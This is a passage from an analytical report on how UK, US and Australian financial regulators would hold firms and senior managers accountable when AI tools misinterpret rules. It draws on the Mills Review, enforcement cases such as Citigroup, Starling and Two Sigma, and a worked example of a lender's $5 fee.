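By these categories, most AI-derived readings fall under "consultant", where Mills thinks the regime works. But the officer who approves 80 answers a day is in effect authorising decisions the tool has already made, so the harder category fits better. A firm that classifies its tools by its written procedures, without looking at what staff do, will underestimate how difficult its managers' position is.

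Mills's third recommendation covers accountability. It asks the FCA to consider monitoring the move towards more autonomous AI and adapting its frameworks, through five actions:

- track how firms give AI more autonomy
- clarify how existing regimes apply, including "how senior managers demonstrate reasonable steps"
- strengthen what it expects firms to show about outcomes and controls
- use evidence from supervision to decide whether the frameworks need further change
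- make its own policy and rulemaking respond faster

In his fifth recommendation, Mills adds that the FCA should consider clarifying who is responsible when AI agents act for consumers. He proposed no change to the legal test for reasonable steps and set no deadline for clarifying it, although he wanted a separate review, within three to six months, of which AI services the FCA should regulate. His recommendations do not bind the FCA.

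The FCA welcomed the Mills Review and said that relying on the Consumer Duty and the senior managers regime had helped it keep pace. But *The Mills Review*, a summary by the law firm CMS, describes the application of "reasonable steps" as an open question.

Rundle (2026) writes in *AI exposes senior management accountability gap* that the FCA's October examples did little to clarify its expectations. The FCA's November page on AI agents restated a responsibility that nobody had seriously disputed. As of early December 2026, the FCA does not seem to have published separate guidance on how much testing or understanding makes a manager's reliance on AI reasonable.

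The regime may also change. Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) reported in July that a bill before the House of Lords would remove the regime's more prescriptive requirements from statute, and that lawyers expected it to become law by the end of 2026. Managers should check the current rules before relying on an older summary of their duties, including one from an AI tool.

### When US compliance officers are charged

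FINRA stated in Regulatory Notice 22-10 (2022) that it charges a chief compliance officer under its supervision rule only if the brokerage firm gave the officer supervisory responsibilities, in its written procedures or otherwise, and the officer did not carry them out reasonably. The job title alone does not make the officer liable for the firm's poor supervision, because the role is normally advisory.

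Many firms make the compliance officer responsible for writing and updating those procedures. An officer who copies an AI tool's misreading of a rule into them may meet the first condition. Whether the officer acted reasonably depends on what they did to check the reading. FINRA is more likely to bring a charge if the officer ignored red flags or if customers were harmed. It is less likely to if the firm gave the officer too few staff, too many other duties or poorly defined responsibilities.

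This could protect the officer with 80 answers to check in a day. The officer would be better protected if they had told the firm's executives in writing that the workload was impossible, and FINRA might then ask why the executives did nothing.

Senior SEC officials have described three situations in which the SEC typically charges compliance officers: they took part in the misconduct, they misled or obstructed the SEC, or they failed wholesale to do their job. One wrong reading of a rule by an AI tool fits none of these. An officer who had a chatbot write the entire compliance manual and never compared it with the firm's business might fit the third. An officer who writes a justification for the reading after examiners ask for one, and backdates it, fits the second.

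The MoneyGram case is an example of a failure serious enough for authorities to pursue a compliance officer personally. Thomas Haider was chief compliance officer of MoneyGram, which transfers money through thousands of local outlets. In 2014 FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that enforces anti-money-laundering law, imposed a $1 million penalty on him. It alleged that he had wilfully failed to maintain an effective anti-money-laundering programme, and had not cut off outlets despite information that strongly suggested they were taking part in fraud. Haider argued that the law allowed such a penalty only against the company, but a federal court disagreed in 2016. He settled the next year for $250,000 and agreed not to do compliance work for a money transmitter for three years.

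The problem in Haider's case was how he responded to facts he already had. An officer who believes an AI tool's unqualified answer has had no comparable warning. But the officer has been warned if the tool's first four answers were that a rule applied and the officer adopted a contrary fifth answer, or if a colleague who had read the rule objected. Keeping the wrong policy after such a warning is closer to Haider's conduct than to an honest mistake.

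The same officer would often be more exposed to personal liability in London, where the head of compliance is usually an approved senior manager. The FCA needs to prove only that the manager failed to take reasonable steps, not that the failure was wilful or wholesale.

### What Australian directors must read for themselves

Australia's Financial Accountability Regime, which resembles the UK's, requires named executives to take reasonable steps to prevent material breaches of certain laws. It has applied to banks since March 2024 and to insurers and pension trustees since March 2025. ASIC, the country's conduct regulator, noted in an October 2024 report on 23 financial firms that directors' ordinary duty of care extends to AI, and that directors should know how far they rely on AI-generated information in their own jobs.

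An older Australian case may be a better guide to how courts would treat AI interpretations of rules. In *ASIC v Healey* (2011), the directors of the Centro property group had approved accounts that wrongly classified about A$1.5 billion of short-term debt as long-term. The company's finance staff and outside auditors had missed the error. The Federal Court still held that the directors had breached their duty of care, because they had to read the accounts themselves and knew enough about the debts to see that something was wrong.

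The $5 error is similar. The relevant sentence is short, the product manager knows about the fee, and a careful reader can connect the two without expertise. If relying on qualified auditors doesn't excuse directors who miss an obvious classification error, executives will find it hard to justify missing an obvious error about a rule because they relied on a chatbot. The comparison is weaker for technical rules. The judge expected directors to understand basic accounting, but a court would be unlikely to expect a bank's chief executive to trace a chain of amendments to a capital standard.

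### Errors that no one could see

HCR Law's *FCA's AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026) reports that some people in the industry think it is unduly burdensome to hold managers personally accountable for AI systems they do not fully understand, and that the FCA replies that it is reasonable to expect some understanding. The industry's argument has real force, because even a model's developer can't predict which sentence of which regulation the model will misread, so a manager can't either.

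A manager can find out that a model misreads rules without looking inside it. Suppose a head of compliance is responsible for 1,200 AI-derived readings, of which 36 are wrong, and has a lawyer check 60 of the 1,200, chosen at random. The sample has about an 84% chance of including at least one error. At 15 minutes per reading, the check takes 15 hours. If earlier reviewers had reduced the errors to 11, the chance would fall to about 43%, and the manager might need a larger sample.

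The same sample has only a 5% chance of including any particular wrong reading. The manager could therefore fairly say that nobody at that level would have noticed the one error that later harmed customers, but it would be much harder to claim that the tool's tendency to make such errors was unknowable. The duty concerns the decision to rely on the tool, and within a week the manager could have had good evidence about whether to do so.

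Managers already rely on lawyers whose reasoning they can't inspect, and a regulator can judge reliance on AI in much the same way. A subtle error may get through even if the manager tested the tool, assigned competent reviewers and acted on their findings. If one does, the firm has broken the rule, but the manager has taken reasonable steps and should not be penalised.

Some personal liability may also be worth keeping. Mills argues that in a technological arms race it could discourage firms from treating penalties as a cost of growth. However, if liability is too strict, managers may refuse to use tools that would reduce errors. If it depends only on what managers knew, they may avoid asking about problems. The FCA's factors partly avoid this second risk because they include what a manager should have known.

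The decision to rely on an AI tool is harder to judge when nobody consciously made it, for instance because a supplier added AI to existing software or staff used it on their own phones. A manager can then be criticised only for not finding out, and a reasonable effort might be to ask each team once a quarter how it reached its most important interpretations. When an agent rewrites policies overnight, a manager has decided once to rely on it, and that decision covers every interpretation the agent produces afterwards. That manager needs stronger evidence than a colleague who approves one answer at a time, and has to keep collecting it for as long as the agent runs.

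## What earlier enforcement cases over automated systems show

Searches up to early December 2026 found no case in which a financial regulator penalised a firm for following an AI tool's reading of a rule, although a regulator could have settled one privately. To predict how a supervisor would respond, a firm has to reason from analogous cases, such as those involving banks that misreported their finances or an investment adviser that left a known flaw in its models.

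Risk Management Magazine's *How Regulatory Enforcement Is Shaping AI Compliance on Wall Street* (2026) points out that a firm can't use the technology's novelty as a defense, so the lack of a precedent shouldn't reassure anyone.

### The nearest cases that involve AI

The closest case concerns a private investor in Sweden who had sold a business to Ecoclime, a listed property technology company, mostly for Ecoclime shares. A company he owned held the shares, and he wanted to move them to himself before winding it up. He looked for advice on ChatGPT, among other places, according to the Swedish news report *Frågade ChatGPT om aktieaffär* (Colliander, 2026). On 30 October 2025 he offered 934,000 shares from the company's account at SEK 0.31 each. A few minutes later he placed an order to buy the same number at the same price from his own account. The trade made up about 98.7% of that day's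 volume in the share, and Sweden's financial supervisor considered it a misleading signal about supply and demand.

The Stockholm District Court ordered a man to pay SEK 30,000, about a tenth of the value of his trade, for market manipulation. He said it had not occurred to him that the trade might be illegal, but the court held that the EU's market abuse regulation requires neither intent nor negligence. So an honest belief that the trade was legal would have made no difference, even if it had come from a chatbot. The court noted that the amount was limited and that the trade seemed to be a one-off.

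It is unclear what ChatGPT told him, or whether he even asked if the trade was legal. He was also not a regulated firm with a duty to maintain compliance procedures. The case therefore does not show how much checking a supervisor would expect from a bank.

A case from the legal profession bears more directly on the checking of AI output. In *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank* (2025), an English solicitor relied on legal research that his client had done with AI, without verifying it. According to the law firm Kingsley Napley (2026), some of the authorities did not exist and others did not support the argument. The solicitor apologised and was later referred to his professional regulator. But solicitors owe duties to the court that compliance officers do not.

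Businesses also increasingly pay for false answers their chatbots give customers, according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026). In those disputes the customers relied on the chatbot, whereas the $5 lender relied on a tool itself and its borrowers never saw the answer.

### An interpretation that nobody challenged

In November 2019 the PRA fined three of Citigroup's UK businesses £43.89 million over errors in their regulatory returns between June 2014 and December 2018. The case is the most useful precedent for firms' use of AI to interpret rules, because the PRA criticised how the bank interpreted rules as well as the figures it reported. The businesses mainly breached Fundamental Rule 6, which requires a firm to organise and control its affairs responsibly and effectively.

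Some of the errors concerned the liquidity coverage ratio, which compares a bank's stock of easily sold assets with the cash it would expect to lose in a thirty-day crisis. One employee in Budapest had primary responsibility for interpreting the rules on this ratio at Citigroup's UK broker-dealer. The same employee designed spreadsheet tools for the returns and reviewed data that colleagues in Mumbai had prepared. The employee may have discussed interpretations informally, but no committee challenged them and nobody formally recorded them. The PRA blamed the firm for depending so heavily on one person and did not criticise the employee.

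An AI tool might have helped the employee reach answers faster, and perhaps better ones, but the firm would still have had one person's unrecorded view, which no one else had checked. The PRA expected firms to ensure that such decisions are "challenged, validated and documented appropriately", and repeated much of this in its 2021 letter on regulatory returns.

Several of the broker-dealer's interpretations were wrong. It counted optional end dates when calculating how long certain derivatives would last, although the European Banking Authority had published specific guidance against this. In some cases its systems still applied UK rules years after EU rules had replaced them in January 2014. The software also assumed that certain agreements always settled in dollars, but some settled in other currencies, and nobody had recorded a reason for the assumption.

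The PRA was more lenient about debatable readings of the rules. An outside review found errors that had understated the broker-dealer's risk-weighted assets by $15.4 billion. Correcting them lowered its main capital ratio from 11.8% to 10.3%. In a footnote, the PRA attributed $6.1 billion of the understatement to an interpretation issue that it had received notice of and that EU bodies later clarified. It attributed another $2 billion to a "justifiable approach" to the capital rules. So more than half of the understatement came from readings that the PRA did not treat as plain mistakes.

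By the same reasoning, a lender could probably defend treating the optional fee for faster funding as exempt if it had written down why it did so.

The PRA also warned firms not to be reassured by routine checks for unusual changes. Such checks miss a figure that is wrong in the same way every month. The $5 lender's monthly test for a fifth instalment has the same weakness.

### An error that a bank was slow to report

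In December 2021 the PRA fined Standard Chartered £46.55 million in a case that involved errors in liquidity reports and had little to do with the meaning of rules. In late 2017 the PRA was concerned that dollars might drain out of the bank, so it asked the bank to hold enough to survive 91 days without currency markets or most wholesale funding, and to report its position daily. Between March 2018 and May 2019 the bank found five errors in those reports, mostly due to faults in its data and systems.

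| Error | Effect on the reported dollar position | Bank found it | Bank told the PRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.8 billion too low | 7 March 2018 | Not at the time |
| 2 | $10 billion too high | 15 May 2018 | 29 May 2018 |
| 3 | $3.3 billion too high | After error 2 | 30 July 2018 |
| 4 | $7.9 billion too high | 28 November 2018 | 1 April 2019 |
| 5 | $2.5 billion too high | 28 May 2019 | 3 June 2019 |

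The PRA found that the bank's controls were inadequate, in breach of Fundamental Rule 6. It also found a breach of Fundamental Rule 7, which requires firms to be open and cooperative with the PRA, but only over error 4. Staff discovered that error when they noticed a positive number in a spreadsheet cell that should have held zero or a negative one. The bank had counted collateral belonging to clients without counting its return to them. Over the next four months, staff who knew of the problem attended meetings with the PRA about liquidity but did not mention it.

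Standard Chartered confirmed the error in mid-February but did not report it while a wider review, partly of unrelated matters, continued. A compliance team that suspects that an AI tool has misread definitions could easily do the same, because it would want to recheck all 1,200 readings before reporting any. The case suggests that a UK firm should report a serious suspicion early and send the details later. US lenders generally have no equivalent duty to report their own mistakes, though they may gain from doing so.

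### Screening software that nobody tested

In September 2024 the FCA fined Starling, a UK app-based bank, £28.96 million, partly because its software had checked customers against only 39 of the 3,088 people on the UK government's consolidated list of financial sanctions. Banks have to avoid dealing with people on that list. The fault lasted from July 2017 until Starling corrected it in February 2023.

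The FCA found that Starling had breached Principle 3, which requires firms to take reasonable care to organise and control their affairs. Starling had no formal method for testing its sanctions-screening software, either at introduction or later, and no record of any tests. It also did not track how many alerts the software produced. A review in January 2023 found that the software had raised no sanctions alerts about individual customers for seven months. When the bank corrected the settings and rescreened about 3.5 million customers, it got roughly 48,000 alerts. Most such alerts are false matches, but at least one person under sanctions had opened an account.

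Seven months without an alert should have been a warning, like a reviewer who never rejects an AI tool's reading.

Starling's software may have reflected a mistaken view of what the law required, as well as a technical fault, and the bank left that view in place for nearly two years after the FCA questioned it. In March 2021 the FCA told the bank that it was in practice screening only for people with known links to the UK, contrary to its own policy. The bank had accepted the risk of missing a sanctioned person who moved to the UK unnoticed, and gave limited reasons for being comfortable with it. Its later review found an insufficient understanding of how to use the list.

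The fine also covered a separate breach. In 2021 Starling had agreed to a requirement, with 20 detailed sub-requirements, not to open accounts for high-risk customers, but it opened 54,359 such accounts. Consultants later found that the engineers who had to change the bank's systems did not know the requirement existed, and that senior managers disagreed about who was responsible for it. A firm can therefore read a rule accurately and still breach it if nobody explains the rule to the people who build the control.

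According to the PRA, one of Citigroup's liquidity spreadsheets contained fundamental errors of logic that testing before launch had missed. The bank's own standards called for tests every quarter, but it also ran none of these, because it meant to replace the spreadsheet soon. It used the spreadsheet until December 2017, more than two years after the liquidity rules took effect. Many firms probably see the chatbots their compliance officers use as temporary too.

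Regulators can also use rules written for a particular kind of automation. In May 2024 the PRA fined a Citigroup business £33.88 million under several rules, including one that requires effective systems and risk controls for algorithmic trading. No comparable rule covers AI tools that interpret rules, so a regulator would have to rely on general duties like those in the Starling case.

### A flaw that the firm already knew about

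Two Sigma is a New York investment adviser that trades using computer models. According to the SEC (2025), its employees had recognised weaknesses in some of those models by March 2019, but the firm did not reasonably address them. The law firm Carlton Fields reports in its summary, *Builder of Investment Models Deviates From Blueprint*, that staff warned senior managers that people could change the models without authorisation, and that Two Sigma delayed effective safeguards. Between 2021 and 2023, one employee made dozens of unauthorised changes, which affected 14 models in live use.

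A flaw in Two Sigma's models cost some clients about $165 million and earned others more than $400 million that they should not have gained. The SEC charged the firm with breaching its fiduciary duties and with compliance and supervisory failures. Two Sigma voluntarily repaid the $165 million and agreed to pay $90 million in penalties, without admitting or denying wrongdoing. Not all of the $90 million was for the flaw in the models, because the penalties also covered a breach of the rule protecting whistleblowers.

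The case went ahead even though the clients as a group came out ahead. This is relevant to the argument that a firm should be free to use an AI tool if it misreads fewer rules than the firm's lawyers would. Fewer misreadings overall are a good reason to adopt the tool, but they would be a weak answer to customers harmed by a defect that staff had already reported. If a compliance officer tells managers that the tool tends to miss definitions in separate sections, and they do nothing, each later misreading of this kind looks less like an accident.

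The case also points to a weakness that accuracy tests can miss. An AI tool depends on stored instructions and documents, and someone who edits either can change how it interprets many rules at once. A firm should therefore know who can make such edits and keep a record of the edits made.

### False claims about AI

In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, settled SEC charges that they had falsely claimed to use AI in their investment strategies. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000 (Wallace, 2024, *'AI washing' meets marketing rule*). In January 2025 the SEC settled with Presto, a technology company, over its statements to investors about its AI product. The SEC found that Presto had breached the ban on misleading statements in securities sales and rules on company reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments*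 (2025).

A firm can learn little from these cases about whether it may rely on AI, because the wrongdoing was in how firms described their systems. The cases still matter to a firm that advertises its compliance methods. If the $5 lender tells investors that an AI system checks every product against current law, when one employee asked a chatbot one question, the claim could mislead them even if the chatbot was right. Firms may also be tempted to understate their use of AI, for example by presenting a chatbot's answer as legal advice, which could be just as misleading.

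### What raised and lowered the fines

UK regulators publish the steps by which they arrive at a fine, which makes it possible to see how much each factor counted.

| Step | Citigroup (PRA, 2019) | Starling (FCA, 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Profit from the breach | None found | £959,426, including interest |
| Revenue used as the base | £6.43 billion | £1.12 billion |
| Percentage for seriousness | 25% | 15% |
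| Result of the formula | About £1.61 billion | About £168 million |
| Figure after a cut for proportionality | £57 million | £40 million |
| Aggravating and mitigating factors | 10% increase | No change |
| Discount for settling early | 30% | 30% |
| Fine | £43.89 million | £28.96 million |

The regulators give the least explanation for the largest adjustment to a fine. The PRA cut Citigroup's figure by about 96% because it would otherwise have been disproportionate, and the FCA cut Starling's by about 76%, partly in light of earlier cases. Aggravating and mitigating factors then changed the fines by a tenth or not at all. A lawyer therefore cannot reliably tell a client the exact percentage by which reporting an error will reduce a fine.

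The factors still counted, often at an earlier step, and duration is the clearest example. The FCA based Starling's fine on its revenue over all four years of the breach, so a breach half as long would have roughly halved that base. The PRA used a single year's revenue for Citigroup, but it treated the length of the failings as a sign of their seriousness.

Earlier warnings counted against the firm in every one of the larger cases. Citigroup had known of problems with its data since at least 2013, and that year the Irish central bank fined a related company for failings that included inaccurate liquidity reports. The FCA counted it against Starling that a February 2022 letter had reminded thousands of firms to keep their sanctions controls robust. Since a letter to the whole industry counted, a firm should assume that FINRA's published warning about incorrect interpretations of rules would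 too.

Reporting an error and cooperating helped firms, but did not outweigh a long history of problems. Citigroup told the PRA about a large mistake in its liquidity ratio, identified several of its own system failings and cooperated with the investigation. The PRA still raised its fine by 10% after weighing these factors against the firm's earlier history, which it gave more weight. Starling's repairs and full cooperation offset the warning it had received.

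Firms that gave back money also had to pay penalties. Two Sigma repaid its clients' losses in full and paid penalties equal to more than half that amount. Starling surrendered the profit from its high-risk accounts on top of the main fine, and the 30% discount did not apply to the surrendered profit.

Poor record-keeping was itself a failing at both UK banks. Citigroup could not show the basis for several interpretations in its systems, and Starling could not show that anyone had tested its software. When a firm uses AI to interpret a rule, its record can start with the conversation with the tool, but that alone would not have met the PRA's expectation that interpretations be challenged and validated.

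### Why the fines are only a rough guide

All of these firms settled. A firm that settles saves legal costs and avoids a public dispute with its supervisor, and in the UK it gets the discount, so it may accept findings that it could have contested. No tribunal tested the PRA's view that Citigroup's interpretation process was inadequate. The Swedish investor refused the supervisor's proposed penalty, so the supervisor had to go to court, but the court decided the case without a main hearing.

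The sample is also skewed, because the public learns about the firms regulators fined and rarely about those they let off. Suppose 100 firms misread a rule, 80 of them report it promptly, and the regulator fines two of those 80 and ten of the other 20. Reporting would then have cut the chance of a fine from 50% to 2.5%. Someone who read only the 12 published cases would see two firms that reported and were fined anyway, and might conclude that reporting is pointless.

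These cases are a limited guide to how supervisors would treat AI-derived readings, mainly because they mostly concern firms that failed to carry out a known rule. Standard Chartered knew that it needed 91 days of dollar liquidity, and nobody disputed that Starling had to screen for people under sanctions. Only the Citigroup case deals at length with how a firm decides what a rule means, and interpretation was one of five groups of failings there, so the case does not show what fine the PRA would have imposed for that failing alone.

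Citigroup was a bank of global importance, with a duty to keep its supervisor informed about its finances. A regulator would expect simpler committees at a small lender, but would probably still expect someone there to have read the regulation.

### The $5 lender, twice

Suppose the lender makes 400 loans a day, seven days a week, each with the compulsory $5 fee and no disclosures. In one version, a lawyer rereads Regulation Z after 30 days and finds the mistake. The lender stops, refunds every borrower, tells its supervisor within a week and rechecks the tool's other readings. In the other version, a borrower complains after 30 days that the fee is a finance charge that the lender should have disclosed. A clerk files the complaint away, and the lender continues making the loans for two more years, until an examiner finds the mistake.

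| Factor | Error found in a month | Complaint ignored for two years |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the breach | 30 days | 760 days |
| Loans without disclosures | 12,000 | 304,000 |
| Fees collected | $60,000 | $1.52 million |
| Warning | None before the lawyer's check | A specific one on day 30 |
| How the supervisor learned | From the lender | From its own examination |
| Repayment | Complete and voluntary | None before the examination |
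| Records | Show the mistake, who found it and the correction | Show an unanswered complaint |

The CFPB's penalty tiers illustrate the difference in the United States. At the original limit of $5,000 a day for an ordinary breach, the first lender faces a maximum penalty of $150,000. If ignoring the complaint makes the second lender reckless, the limit rises to $25,000 a day for the next 730 days, bringing its total maximum to about $18.4 million. The second breach lasted about 25 times as long, but its maximum penalty is more than 120 times as high because ignoring the warning raised the level of fault. Actual penalties could be far lower.

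The FCA's method gives smaller numbers but a similar pattern. If the lender were British and the FCA applied 5% to the first version's revenue, the result would be $3,000. The FCA might raise that amount to deter others, or decide the case was not worth pursuing. At 15%, the result for the second version would be $228,000. The FCA could add the $1.52 million in fees, less any refunds, and treat the complaint as an aggravating factor.

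Many real complaints will be less clear. A borrower may write only that $5 seems a lot for a $200 loan, and the lender can't tell from this that it has misread anything. A firm could still look up the original interpretation when it receives such complaints, particularly if several concern the same fee.

The lender might also respond to the complaint by having a compliance officer paste it into the same AI tool and ask whether the loans are exempt. If the tool again misses the words "finance charge", the officer will tell the borrower that Regulation Z does not apply and close the file. The lender's records would then show a prompt reply and a second check, but the check would have come from the tool that made the original error. An examiner would probably see little difference between this and ignoring the complaint, because nobody had read the rule.
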